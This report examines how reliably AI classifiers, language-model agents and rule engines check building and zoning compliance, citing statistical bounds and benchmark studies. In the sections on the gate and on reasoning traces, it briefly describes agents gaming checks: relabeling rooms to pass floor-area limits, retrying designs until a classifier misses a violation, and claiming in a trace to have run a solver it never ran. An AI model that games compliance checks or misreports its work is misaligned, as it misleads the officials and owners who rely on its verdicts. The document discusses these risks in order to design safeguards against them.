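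(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time.

Fifty designs without a violation support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. It takes 300 such designs to support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. The bound shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. A city that approves 10,000 proposals a year at a failure rate just under 0.1% could still approve nearly ten unlawful ones.

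The classifier in the worked example would almost certainly fail the larger test. About 0.6% of the proposals it passes are violations, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 18. One violation in 3,000 is enough to raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the city then fixed the fault, it would need a fresh sample, because the other 2,999 results come from the old version of the system.

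The bound also depends on how the city chooses and judges the cases. If the sample contains 3,000 houses from one subdivision, all built to the same few plans, it amounts to far fewer than 3,000 independent cases. The bound covers only violations that the experts would notice. It also applies only to proposals like those in the sample, so a record from single-family houses provides very little evidence about apartment towers.

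### Choosing a threshold with a bound on average error

A city can also decide in advance how much error it will accept and then look for a threshold that keeps to it. Conformal risk control is a method for doing this. It uses a set of calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training. For each possible setting λ of the system, the city calculates a loss on every case, such as 1 if a violation passes and 0 otherwise. The method takes the least cautious setting that satisfies

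(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration cases, R(λ) is their average loss, B is the largest possible loss on one case and α is the average loss that the city will accept. With that setting, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives this rule together with the guarantee.

Suppose the city has 999 calibration cases and will accept an average of one false approval per 100 proposals. With B equal to 1, the condition becomes (misses + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the city needs a threshold that misses at most nine violations in the calibration set. Adding 1 has the same effect as counting the next, unseen case as a miss.

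A classifier limited to one false approval per 100 proposals could still miss a tenth of all violations if one proposal in ten breaks a rule. To limit the share of violations that get through, the city should calibrate the classifier's threshold on violations alone. With 99 past violations, a threshold that misses at most four of them keeps the expected share of missed violations to 5% or less.

If the city sets α to zero, the extra 1 keeps the left side of the condition at or above 1/1,000, even if the classifier misses nothing in the calibration set. No threshold can then qualify based on the calibration cases, so the city must go back to flagging everything.

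The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets and new cases, so the error rate can exceed the limit in some months. Its usefulness depends on which errors the loss counts. Kashyap and Wasu plan a similar rule for their detector, under which it would miss at most 5% of changed pixels. They point out that the detector could meet this limit and still miss a small building entirely, so they would count missed buildings separately.

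The standard method requires that the loss never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed violations meet this condition, because lowering the threshold never makes the classifier miss a violation it would have caught before. The share of flags that are false alarms may not meet it, because that share can rise or fall as the threshold drops. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but the result may be too cautious to be useful. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, meaning roughly that one more calibration case would barely change the result.

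Calibration doesn't help if new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, as happens when a council amends its ordinance. Suppose the council lowers the maximum floor area ratio from 0.6 to 0.5. On the invented lot, the limit drops from 3,000 square feet to 2,500, so a house of 2,800 square feet becomes unlawful. Suppose the change also makes 200 of the 900 lawful proposals in the worked example unlawful. The classifier learned from cases decided under the old limit, so if it flags these 200 at the same rate as the other lawful proposals, it flags 20 and passes 180. The 815 proposals that pass now contain 185 violations instead of 5. The city can't detect this from the scores, because they haven't changed. It has to wait for enough decisions under the new limit before it can calibrate again, whereas software that applies the rule directly needs only one number changed.

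A planning agent could get an unlawful design past a classifier through repeated attempts, even without intending to. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of violations, and the agent submits a new design whenever one is flagged. If the agent tries up to 20 unlawful designs for the same lot, and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An exact check of floor area would reject an oversized house every time.

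### Language models are statistical systems too

A language model fits Yang and colleagues' definition of statistical learning quite well, because it also learns patterns from past data. Its verdict that "the design complies" is the output of a trained statistical system, like a classifier's score. A city can test a sample of n verdicts and, if it finds no errors, bound the error rate at 3/n. It can also have the model give a score and use conformal risk control to choose a threshold. Neither method guarantees an error rate of zero. Having the model write out its steps may reduce errors, but the city would have to measure by how much.

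There are good reasons to prefer agents to classifiers for many planning tasks. An agent can read an amended ordinance and apply its new requirements on the day it takes effect, without waiting for hundreds of new decisions to learn from. Its reasoning trace also gives a reviewer something to check, while a classifier may offer only a score such as 0.31. But for both, any bound on the error rate under the old ordinance no longer holds once the ordinance is amended.

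The best defense of Yang and colleagues' agents is that a symbolic checker tests their proposals. An agent that sends 3,040 and 3,000 to an exact checker gets the right answer every time, however unreliable its own arithmetic. If "reasoning agent" means a language model together with such a checker, then the agent can offer a conditional guarantee for each proposal, which a classifier alone can't.

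This compares a classifier without a checker to a language model with one, but an engineer could give the classifier the same checker. Suppose a program uses a classifier to rank a catalogue of 500 house plans by how likely each is to violate the rules on a given lot. It checks the plans in order, starting with the least likely to violate the rules, and issues the first that passes. Every plan it issues satisfies the coded rules, under the same five premises that an agent would need. In the algorithm by Yang and colleagues, the checking step takes only the proposal and the set of hard constraints as inputs, not the reasoning trace, so a given proposal would get the same result whether it came from a language model, a ranked catalogue or an architect.

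The guarantee therefore comes from the checker. The choice between an agent and a classifier affects other things, such as the quality of the proposals and how many of them pass the check. If the checker reports that the house is 40 square feet too big, an agent can take six inches off its width, whereas the catalogue program can only try the next plan.

To prevent false approvals, the checker has to test every proposal that is about to be issued, including those that the classifier or the agent treats as safe. In Foncier innovant, officials examine only what the software has flagged, so they can remove false alarms but never find the pools it missed. A planning system that worked this way would clear the 90 lawful proposals in the worked example but still let the 5 violations through.

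Once a checker tests every design against the coded rules, a classifier adds nothing to compliance with those rules, though it can still save time by ranking designs before a slow check. The Sénat's report makes a similar distinction for public administration, recommending AI for tasks that suit a statistical approach, such as detecting fraud, and conventional software for calculations with only one right answer, such as the amount of tax due. Comparing a floor area with its limit is one of those calculations. A classifier is much better suited to finding undeclared construction, because there is no drawing to check.

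## How reliable step-by-step reasoning is without an outside check

Without a symbolic checker, a reasoning agent's only evidence that a house complies is its own reasoning trace. The trace can be useful, and language models now answer many questions about zoning codes correctly, but a trace doesn't prove that the house complies. Researchers have measured error rates from about 4% to more than half, depending on the task and on whether the model is given the text of the law.

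### Why a reasoning trace is not a proof

In a formal proof, every line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a program can check that it does. A reasoning trace is all generated text, and nothing enforces such a rule, so the conclusion may not follow from the steps.

Suppose an agent correctly calculates a limit of 3,000 square feet and a floor area of 3,040 for the invented house at its original width, but then wrongly concludes that the house complies. A careful reader would catch the error here, but might miss it on the ninth page of a trace that covers 20 rules.

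Other faults are harder to see in the agent's reasoning trace. If the agent gives the maximum floor area ratio as 0.65 instead of 0.6, its arithmetic can still be correct and its conclusion can still follow from that figure, so the reader has to check the ordinance to find the mistake. If the agent never looked for an overlay district, the trace won't mention one, and checking every line won't reveal the omission. The agent can also claim to have done work it didn't do, such as running a solver.

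Bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, too. An agent that leaves out the upper storey of the trimmed house will calculate 1,500 square feet and correctly conclude that the house is within its limit. A test that grades only final answers would pass this agent, although the same mistake would let it approve a two-storey house with up to twice the permitted floor area.

The answer can also change when someone asks the same question again. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2026), in *The Costs of Housing Regulation*, measured how much answers still vary at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. In each of five runs, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo two questions about 30 American municipalities and took the most common of ten answers to each question. Any two runs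 agreed about 91% of the time on how many zoning districts a municipality had, and about 93% of the time on whether it capped or phased its building permits. Fixing the random seed, which should make a program's random choices repeatable, did not help. This may be partly because the provider's computers send the same question through different parts of the model on different occasions.

Repeating a question is still an easy way to find doubtful answers. In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues sampled each of their legal questions ten times and found that the most common answer was less likely to misstate the law the more often it recurred. Bartik and colleagues, however, found only a weak relation between consistency and accuracy on their zoning questions. Agreement can't establish that an answer is right, because a model can misread a clause the same way every time.

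### Reading a zoning code

An agent that recommends a building has to read the rules correctly and then produce a design that obeys them. It can do one well and still fail at the other. For example, it might misread a 30-foot height limit as 35 feet and design a house that meets the wrong limit, or it might read every rule correctly but fail to find a design that satisfies them all.

The most detailed evidence on reading American zoning codes comes from Bartik and colleagues, economists who wanted to compare housing rules across thousands of municipalities. Municipal codes can be far too long for a model to read at once. New York City's has 17.1 million tokens, the units in which models process text, or nearly 13 million words. The economists therefore divided each code into short passages, used software to rank them by how closely their meaning matched a question, and gave GPT-4 Turbo about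 3,000 words of the best matches. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The prompt included instructions to think step by step and justify each step with evidence from the passages, along with notes on how to interpret the question. The economists split some questions into stages. For example, to find a town's longest frontage requirement (the length of street edge a lot must have) for single-family houses, the model first listed the districts that allow such houses and then looked for the frontage rule in each.

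The test covered 30 Massachusetts municipalities that were not used to develop the method. Pioneer Institute researchers had produced the reference answers by classifying local codes by hand around 2004, and answers that were wrong or out of date were corrected. On eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether any district allows apartments above shops, GPT-4 Turbo made 12 errors in 327 answers, an accuracy of 96%. The errors were split evenly between wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. On questions with numerical answers, the average correlation with the reference answers was 0.87.

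A correlation can be high even when few of the numbers are right. If an agent added five feet to every town's height limit, its answers would correlate perfectly with the true limits, but all of them would be wrong. The share of exact answers is more informative for compliance. In a separate sample of 30 California municipalities, a law student judged 89% of the model's answers correct for the smallest minimum lot size and 89% for the longest frontage requirement, after setting aside ambiguous cases. The model's answers were less accurate in a comparison with Massachusetts map data. When the economists sorted each town's largest minimum lot size into one of four bands, the model's answer matched the right band for 77% of the towns.

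Even the 96% may be slightly too high. The law student reviewed only the answers on which the model and the Pioneer Institute disagreed, so any mistake they shared counted as correct.

Most of those disagreements came from errors in the Pioneer study, usually because the town had since changed its ordinance. In four cases the code was ambiguous, and in two the software had not found the relevant passage. The largest group of model errors, nine cases, came from misreading passages the model had been given, most often about whether the code allowed townhouses or limited the number of permits. One of the economists, Gupta, writes in *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, a post on the blog arpitrage, that models are much better at classifying a single sentence than at picking the right one out of a long document. The search software seems to have mostly solved the problem of finding the right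 passage for these towns, whose codes are fairly short. The model still misread passages, even though the prompt had told it to support each step with evidence.

The economists also measured how much each part of the method contributed. With the retrieved passages and the Pioneer Institute's original wording, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 83.5%. Simpler wording and the instruction to reason step by step raised it to 86.0%. Adding the notes on what the questions mean in local practice raised it to 93.9%, and splitting questions into stages and double-checking some answers raised it to 96.7%. For the question about permit limits, the simpler wording and step-by-step instruction reduced accuracy from 83% to 67%, before the notes raised it to 91%. The notes, which people had refined by studying the model's mistakes on other towns, helped considerably more than the instruction to reason.

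A reasoning trace makes a model's answers easier to audit. When asked whether Arlington, Massachusetts, requires or encourages affordable housing, one model answered that new projects with six or more homes must make 15% of them affordable, and it cited section 11.08. A planner can quickly check that section, so the trace is just as useful when the answer is wrong.

These questions are also easier than the ones a planning agent has to answer. They cover what a town allows in general, such as whether apartments are legal in any district. An agent designing a house must get the height limit, setbacks and floor area ratio all right for one lot, including any overlay and any exception for corner lots. Only 12 of the 327 answers were wrong, but those errors could have affected as many as 12 of the 30 towns.

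### Answering from memory

Models do worse when the prompt doesn't include the text of the rules. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, using a prompt that named the code but didn't include it, in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry* (AEC stands for architecture, engineering and construction). A fire code is separate from zoning, but it has the same mixture of numerical thresholds, exceptions and definitions. GPT-5 drafted most of the test material, and two local professionals had to approve each question.

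Among commercial models tested on 400 multiple-choice questions, Grok-4 answered 90% correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 88.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 86% and GPT-4.1 80.5%. Grok-4 may have benefited from searching the web. Models with openly available weights scored from 66% to 79%.

The researchers also asked 100 open questions, which are closer to what an architect would ask. One was whether a restaurant for about 80 people can have a main exit door that swings inward to keep the pavement clear. It cannot, because a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape. Architects and fire engineers graded the answers of four models. The researchers tested one of these models both with and without its "thinking" mode, which makes it reason at length before answering. Average accuracy scores ranged from 57 to 66 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest.

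These scores reflect how serious an answer's errors are, not the percentage of answers that are correct. An answer that cites a real but irrelevant clause gets 80, one that omits critical information gets 60, and one with invented content gets 30. Most answers had "major issues" under this scheme. The graders scored every model higher for clarity than for accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 79 for clarity and 66 for accuracy. Anyone who judges compliance by reading a trace can therefore easily mistake a clear explanation for a correct one.

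Longer reasoning made little difference. Turning on the thinking mode raised Gemini's multiple-choice score from 88.5% to 89.25%, or three more correct answers out of 400. DeepSeek's score rose from 80.75% to 83.5%, while its average response time went from 7 seconds to 68. On the open questions, Gemini's accuracy score rose from about 62 to 64. Qiu and colleagues found no significant gain from these modes. This isn't very surprising, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as the 30-person threshold for the restaurant door. Reasoning should help more with questions that supply the rule and require several calculations, but this test was not designed to isolate those questions.

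How accurately a model recalls the law also depends on where the user lives. Curran and colleagues rewrote 100 posts from a legal advice forum as short scenarios that did not mention a place. They then asked three models that powered popular chatbots in late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) which law would apply in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers compared the models' summaries with the actual provisions and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as a reference to the wrong subsection. The rates of major error were 24%, 37% and 46%, respectively.

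Housing questions had the highest error rate of the four legal topics, at about 65% across the three cities, though they concerned matters such as rental deposits rather than zoning. Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that did not exist. Far more often, the law was real but the answer cited the wrong provision or summarized the law incorrectly. For example, in an answer about a defendant in Sydney who runs away before trial, the model cited a real section as covering arrest warrants, but that section deals with offenders who challenge the loss of their parole. Software that only checked whether each cited statute exists would have missed nearly all of these errors.

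In Australia, 39% of the models' answers citing the Fair Work Act, a national employment law, contained an error, compared with all of those citing the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law. Curran and colleagues suspect this is because models learn less about laws that appear less often in their training text, and that answers about smaller jurisdictions may be even less reliable.

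Zoning rules are set locally, and *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) reports that local ordinances are largely absent from existing machine-readable collections of American law. Cities publish them through commercial websites built for people to browse. An agent that relies on its memory of a small town's setback rules was therefore probably trained on very little of their text. The researchers have collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, which should make it easier to give an agent the right text.

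### Questions for professional planners

Planning also requires knowing which procedure applies and weighing conflicting interests. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, tried to test this wider expertise with UPBench, a set of 405 questions in Chinese and American versions. They ran it on 25 models. Of these, 22 are open-weight models, many of them small, and the other three are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, their developers' cheaper models.

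On questions about planning law and government, the models averaged 93.3% when they only had to recognise a correct statement and 76.3% when they had to apply their knowledge to a case. The researchers attribute this drop to "regulatory hallucination", in which a model mixes rules from different places or periods into a requirement that doesn't exist. That is a serious risk for a planning agent, but the evidence here is thin. Their main example is a very small model wrongly marking a statement about Chinese town planning as true, which is an ordinary mistake rather than an invented rule.

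Scores also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Across all the American application questions, which include calculating how much a site may hold under its regulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.8%, higher than its 95.1% for recall. The smallest model tested scored 27.5%. So the drop in scores from recalling a rule to applying it looks more like a weakness of small models than a permanent feature of language models.

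Deng and colleagues conclude that models lack the practical wisdom of experienced planners, and that some of this gap may be permanent. The test scores provide little support for the claim of permanence. The "Evaluate" level should measure judgement most directly, and its average score is 37.9%. But its questions ask for an exact technical term, such as "multiple nuclei model" for a city with several centres, and a planner with excellent judgement could forget the term. The better evidence comes from experts who read the longer answers. When a variance request set neighbourhood preservation against affordable housing, the models typically listed every consideration and then made no recommendation.

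### Producing a plan that obeys the rules

CityPlanner, the agent from Zhang and colleagues that assigns land uses, adds roads and places charging stations, is the most useful test of the second skill. A DeepSeek model produced far more feasible plans when it had files, an evaluator and a routine for revising its work than when it reasoned in text alone.

The researchers built 5,670 planning problems from map data on Chinese cities. Each problem lists possible actions, on average between 63 and 199 depending on the task and its size, and the agent submits a plan by choosing some of them. For land use, an action assigns one use to one parcel, and the plan should contain the required number of parcels of each type. For roads, an action adds one segment, and the aim is to connect the places people need to travel between. For charging stations, an action puts a particular set of slow, medium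 and fast chargers at one site. Every task has a budget and a limit on the number of actions.

The agent works in a set of folders, one of which holds the problem and the evaluator. It can read both but can't change them, so it can't pass by editing the evaluator. Each time the agent revises its plan, the software runs the evaluator and compares the new version with the best one so far under a fixed rule. A feasible plan always beats an infeasible one, and between two feasible plans the higher score wins. The search stops after a set number of attempts or after three rounds without improvement.

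Under this acceptance rule, once the agent has a feasible plan, it cannot replace it with an infeasible one, however attractive. The algorithm by Yang and colleagues lacks this protection because it can return an altered proposal without checking it. But the rule does not ensure that the agent ever finds a feasible plan. If every attempt fails, the software returns the best of the failed plans, so a city would still need a final check that rejects infeasible plans.

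The table gives the share of each method's plans that were feasible. For EoH and FunSearch, the model writes search programs instead of plans, and the evaluator scores the plans those programs produce.

| Model and method | Land use | Roads | Charging stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reasoning in text only | 22% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, writing search programs (EoH) | 88% | 21% | 98% |
| DeepSeek, writing search programs (FunSearch) | 91% | 32% | 81% |
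| DeepSeek, with files, evaluator and revision | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with the same tools | 15% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on the tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first and fourth rows differ in several ways. The text-only model had no evaluator, but it also couldn't open files, write scripts or follow the routine of building a plan and then improving it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the evaluator alone. The fifth row suggests that an evaluator is not enough. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had all the tools and still failed on more than three-quarters of the problems. It improved only after the researchers trained it on examples of the work and then by trial and error, rewarding it with the plan's score if the plan was feasible and penalizing it if not.

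The trained model's 100% score comes from a benchmark with 378 test problems for each task. By the 3/n rule, a perfect result on 378 problems supports a failure rate below about 0.8%, rather than zero. That limit applies only to similar problems, since the test problems come from the same groups of cities as the training problems.

The constraints are also much simpler than a zoning code. None of them concerns height, setbacks or floor area ratio, and the agent receives them as structured data, so it never has to interpret an ordinance. Some aren't strict. According to the paper's appendix, exceeding the budget or the number of actions makes a plan invalid, but overloaded charging stations and unserved demand only lower its score. A plan could count as feasible and still leave some drivers without a charger. This scoring is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a zoning check it would let a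 plan's other merits make up for breaking a mandatory rule.

If the evaluator has no bugs, it detects every plan that breaks the strict constraints. Suppose a city gives the text-only model 100 land-use problems, runs the evaluator once on each finished plan and issues only the plans that pass. It would issue about 22 plans and have none for the other 78 problems. With the full set of tools, it would issue about 96. The agent's success rate affects how many problems get a plan, but every issued plan is feasible in both cases because the evaluator rejects the rest.

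Without the evaluator, the city would have 100 plans, each with an explanation, and 78 of the plans would be infeasible. To identify those 78, someone would have to add up the costs and count the actions in each plan, as the evaluator does.

As with the ranked catalogue of house plans, a program much simpler than a language model can propose plans if something reliable checks them. Zhang and colleagues compared CityPlanner with conventional search programs, which make small changes to a plan and keep those that help. One of them matched CityPlanner's average score of 0.451 on the largest land-use problems, and another beat it on the smallest road problems, 0.717 to 0.609. But CityPlanner did better in most other comparisons, and programmers have to adapt conventional search to each new task.

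An evaluator still can't catch mistakes in reading the law. If an agent enters a 30-foot height limit as 35 feet, the evaluator will approve a 33-foot house every time.

### Stronger models and lower error rates

Most of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which made 12 errors on the Massachusetts questions, is several generations old. Today's best models would probably make fewer errors on every task described here, and Gupta expects the accuracy of the zoning measurements to keep rising.

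*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models are improving. It tested 25 older models on questions based on China's qualification exam for urban planners, which only about 10% of human candidates pass each year. One model, Qwen2-70B, reached the 60% pass mark in all three subjects. Regulations were the weakest subject, with an average score of 35%, but newer versions mostly did better than their predecessors. For example, the Qwen model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored between 40% and 45% on regulations in version 1.5 and 54% in version 2.

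Comparing scores across benchmarks is much less reliable. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 35% to 40% of the single-answer questions in Zheng and colleagues' test and 95% of the Chinese single-answer recall questions in Deng and colleagues' test, although both tests draw on the same national exam. The model had the same name in both studies, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions and how the researchers extracted and scored the answers. A city would therefore need to see the test questions to judge a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy.

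Results for the newest models on technical rules are only starting to appear. *GEMS-RAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages from engineering standards and has a model answer questions about them. Claude Fable 5 had the highest provisional score of the twelve model configurations compared. The ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show how often the top model is wrong.

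If the error rate did fall to one misread rule in 10,000, the agent would be extremely useful and more reliable than most people who do this work. That rate would still differ from a guarantee in several ways.

A model's error rate is hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30,000 answers without an error to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Bartik and colleagues had 327 yes-or-no answers. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of their initial 100 open questions because the experts disagreed too strongly about the answers. They add that Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. Once a model errs less often than experts disagree, a test that relies on those experts can no longer measure its errors. The developer may also replace the model before testing is finished.

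How often misreadings lead to violations also depends on how close the designs come to the limits. Suppose the agent misreads the maximum floor area ratio of the invented lot as 0.65 and calculates a limit of 3,250 square feet. The mistake does no harm if the owner wants a house of 2,400 square feet, but if the owner wants as much floor area as the law allows, the agent will design a house of 3,250 square feet, which is 250 over the real limit. Floor area is valuable, so many owners will ask for the maximum. An agent that is good at optimising will then violate nearly every limit that it misreads as higher than it is.

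There is little reason to accept even a tiny error rate when comparing numbers, because an exact checker takes almost no computation. A stronger model can write the checking code itself, but somebody then has to check that the code implements the right rule. The check remains just as worthwhile as models improve, even though their proposals get better and fail it less often.

Reading the ordinance is different, because no program can confirm that a reading of ordinary language is correct, and people make mistakes too. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right band of minimum lot size 77% of the time. In a well-known national survey, local governments' answers about their own regulations fell in the right band only 50% of the time. Stronger models may soon read zoning codes more accurately than the planners who administer them, and cities should then use them for that work. The first two premises of the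 conditional guarantee, that the check includes every applicable rule and that the code for each rule has the right meaning, would then be more likely to hold, but they would still be assumptions.

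## Rule engines that test a proposal against coded rules

Rule engines can already check many building rules exactly. A rule engine is software that applies rules written as code to structured facts and gives the same result each time. In *Automatic Building Code Review*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked how much power a 500-square-metre bank may use for lighting under ASHRAE 90.1-2022, an American energy standard for buildings. Language models that could search the text of the standard gave answers of 5,400, 5,500, 7,585 and 3,019 watts. An agent that sent the question to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's rule engine, consistently got the correct answer of 3,019 watts.

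The models' answers depended on which table they used. The standard has one table for ordinary designs and another, in an appendix, for rating a building's energy performance. The larger models often used the one in the appendix. An architect who trusted the highest answer could have installed two and a half times the permitted lighting. COMcheck uses the right table for this question because its programmers chose it in advance, but it can check only the rules they have coded.

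### From facts to a verdict

In 2009, Eastman and colleagues divided automatic checking into four steps: translating the rules into code, preparing the data about the building, running the check and reporting the results. *BIM-based Code Compliance Checking* (2018), a textbook chapter, uses the same division. The last three steps are repeated for every proposal, while a rule has to be translated again only if the law changes.

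For the invented house at its original width of 38 feet, the city's map and land records supply the lot's boundaries, area and zoning district. The house's height, outline and use come from a building model, a structured digital description of its parts. The model represents a wall as an object with a position, dimensions and properties, whereas a scanned drawing shows only a pair of lines. Architects can exchange these models in an open format called IFC (Industry Foundation Classes).

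Programmers attach conditions to each coded rule, such as the districts and uses it covers, and the engine then selects the rules whose conditions match the facts. It can apply an overlay district's lower height limit only if the map data include the overlay and someone has coded the rule that replaces the ordinary limit.

The calculation itself is the easy part. The floor area rule might be a single line of code:

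`floor_area <= 0.6 * lot_area`

Because 3,040 exceeds 3,000, the comparison is false and the engine reports a failure. A useful report also includes the section of the ordinance, both numbers, their sources and the excess of 40 square feet. The house passes the other coded rules. The engine should refer the rule on scale, which is not coded, to an official.

Engines also need a verdict for missing information. If the building model has no height and the software stores the blank as zero, a program that reports a violation only when the height exceeds 30 feet will pass a house of any height. Treating a rule as undetermined when a fact is missing is much safer. Burbank's front setback would often be undetermined, because it depends on the neighbours' houses, which an applicant's building model may well leave out.

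### What Solibri and Singapore check

Rule-based checkers for building design date from the 1980s, and some have worked directly from building models since the 2000s, according to the Technical University of Munich's 2026 notice, *Invitation to the automated design compliance checking (ADCC) Global Summit*. Users of Solibri, a well-known commercial program, assemble checks from ready-made templates. Solibri has more than 50 templates, but they cannot handle many complex requirements, such as escape route analysis, according to TU Wien's *Solibri API checking rule development*. TU Wien researchers have therefore written their own templates in Java. Solibri (2026) has since added an AI assistant, still in beta, to its desktop software.

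Finland has Solibri rules for building permits. According to BUILD UP (2025), a European Commission website about buildings, the program color-codes its results by severity, like traffic lights. The user then decides whether each issue is relevant and requires a change, so the results are closer to advice than to a decision.

Singapore has put only a small part of its ambitious plans for automatic checking into practice. CORENET X is the government's online system for submitting building designs to its regulatory agencies. An early circular made the system mandatory for all new projects from April 2025 and left the automatic checker to "later phases". Since 1 October 2026, the requirement has applied only to new projects with at least 5,000 square metres of floor area, according to the Building and Construction Authority's press release *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design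 for Maintainability measures* (2026). Smaller projects, such as the invented house at about 280 square metres, can stay with the older CORENET 2.0.

The tool that will check CORENET X designs against regulations is still planned, and the government has not announced a release date even for the trial version. CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes three parts. The first tests whether the file follows the IFC format. The second looks for missing information and for mismatches between models from different disciplines, such as architecture and engineering. The third tests selected regulations, such as minimum headroom and the size of bicycle parking. BCA's *Technological Enablers* also limits the tool to "straightforward regulatory requirements". Designers will run it before they submit, and will still have to review the findings and confirm that the design complies.

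One automatic checker had a public trial, from November 2025 to May 2026. Designers could upload building models to the tool, which Solibri and the consultancy AcePLP had developed with BCA. It compared features such as door clearances and ramp gradients with Singapore's accessibility code and linked each problem to the relevant clause. This tool, too, helped designers prepare applications but did not approve them.

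### The gate

A planning agent could consult a rule engine and then ignore the result. The engine's checks are binding only if the surrounding software blocks any recommendation that has not passed them.

The agent proposes a design, and the engine tests it against every applicable rule. If the design passes them all, the software releases it with a record of the facts and the versions of the rules. If it fails any rule, the software returns it to the agent with the reason. If the engine cannot determine whether the design meets a rule, the software holds the design until a person supplies the missing fact or makes the judgement.

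After the agent narrows the example house to 37.5 feet and resubmits it, the engine should repeat every check, including those the house already passed, because fixing one violation can cause another. For example, moving a house back from the street to meet the front setback might make it violate the rear one. The software also needs a limit on the number of attempts, since some lots have no room for the house the owner wants.

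The agent must not be able to change the rules, the engine or the facts about the lot. The facts about the house are harder to protect, because the agent creates them. Many codes exclude some kinds of space from the floor area. If the local code excludes storage rooms, the agent could relabel 40 square feet of bedroom as storage, and the original house would pass without changing its walls. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the agent revises designs until they pass, and relabeling a room is the easiest revision.

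Resubmitting a rejected design can eventually get it past a classifier, but not past a rule engine, which always returns the same verdict for the same design. However, trying many different designs is a very effective way to find gaps in the coded rules.

### ARCHER: agents that write the checks

Programmers need a lot of time to code thousands of rules by hand. In *ARCHER* (2026), Anand, Tan and colleagues at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, use language-model agents to write the code instead. The agents write a program that checks building models against one rule, but they do not design the buildings. The finished program runs without a language model.

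Human experts first have to write a "rule interpretation", which sets out the logic of the rule as an unambiguous series of questions, often drawn as a flow chart. They also label the relevant parts of two building models, one for developing the program and one for testing it. Each part gets one of five verdicts, shown here with examples from a rule on the size of car parking bays.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
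|---|---|---|
| PASS | The part complies | The bay is at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long |
| FAIL | The part breaks the rule | The bay is too narrow or too short |
| ALERT | The building model is incomplete or faulty | The storey has an invalid name |
| MANUAL_CHECK | A person has to decide | The bay measures 10 metres or more in one direction, which is probably a modelling error |
| NA | The rule does not apply | The bay is on level 1 or above |

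One agent plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the development model, compares its verdicts with the experts' labels and reports what to fix. The writing and testing repeat until every verdict matches, for up to 30 rounds. If the tester traces a failure to the plan, it can request a new one, at most twice. Ordinary software controls the order of these steps. When the researchers had a language model control the order instead, accuracy was lower for all four models they tested, though by less than a percentage point for one.

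A program's score is the number of parts on which it agrees with the experts, divided by the number that either the program or the experts labeled. For example, if the experts label four bays and the program gets three right but misses the fourth, it scores 3/4. A program therefore can't raise its score by skipping difficult bays.

The experiment covered ten requirements, with 245 labeled parts for development and 270 for testing. The requirements cover features such as parking bays, staircase widths, the spacing of manholes along a sewer and the routes from rooms to fire escapes. Anand and colleagues derived them from real codes of practice, though an appendix calls them "hypothetical". The test models include some deliberately misleading cases. One parking bay on a 25-degree slope is 5.05 metres long but covers only about 4.6 metres on a flat plan, so a program that measures the plan will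 wrongly fail it.

A single agent given only the written requirement, without the labeled building models, averaged 0.47 accuracy across the four language models. The full ARCHER method averaged 0.85.

| Language model | Accuracy with ARCHER | Average computing cost per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.976 | $4.59 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.954 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.913 | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed to run on one small machine | 0.556 | $0.56 |

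The average of 0.85 somewhat understates the method's performance, because one weak model lowers it. The costs are tiny compared with a programmer's wages, although they leave out the experts' time, which may well be the larger expense. With GPT-5.5, the staircase requirement cost $24.35 and parking bays cost less than a dollar. Rules that relate several parts of a building were generally harder than rules about the size of a single part.

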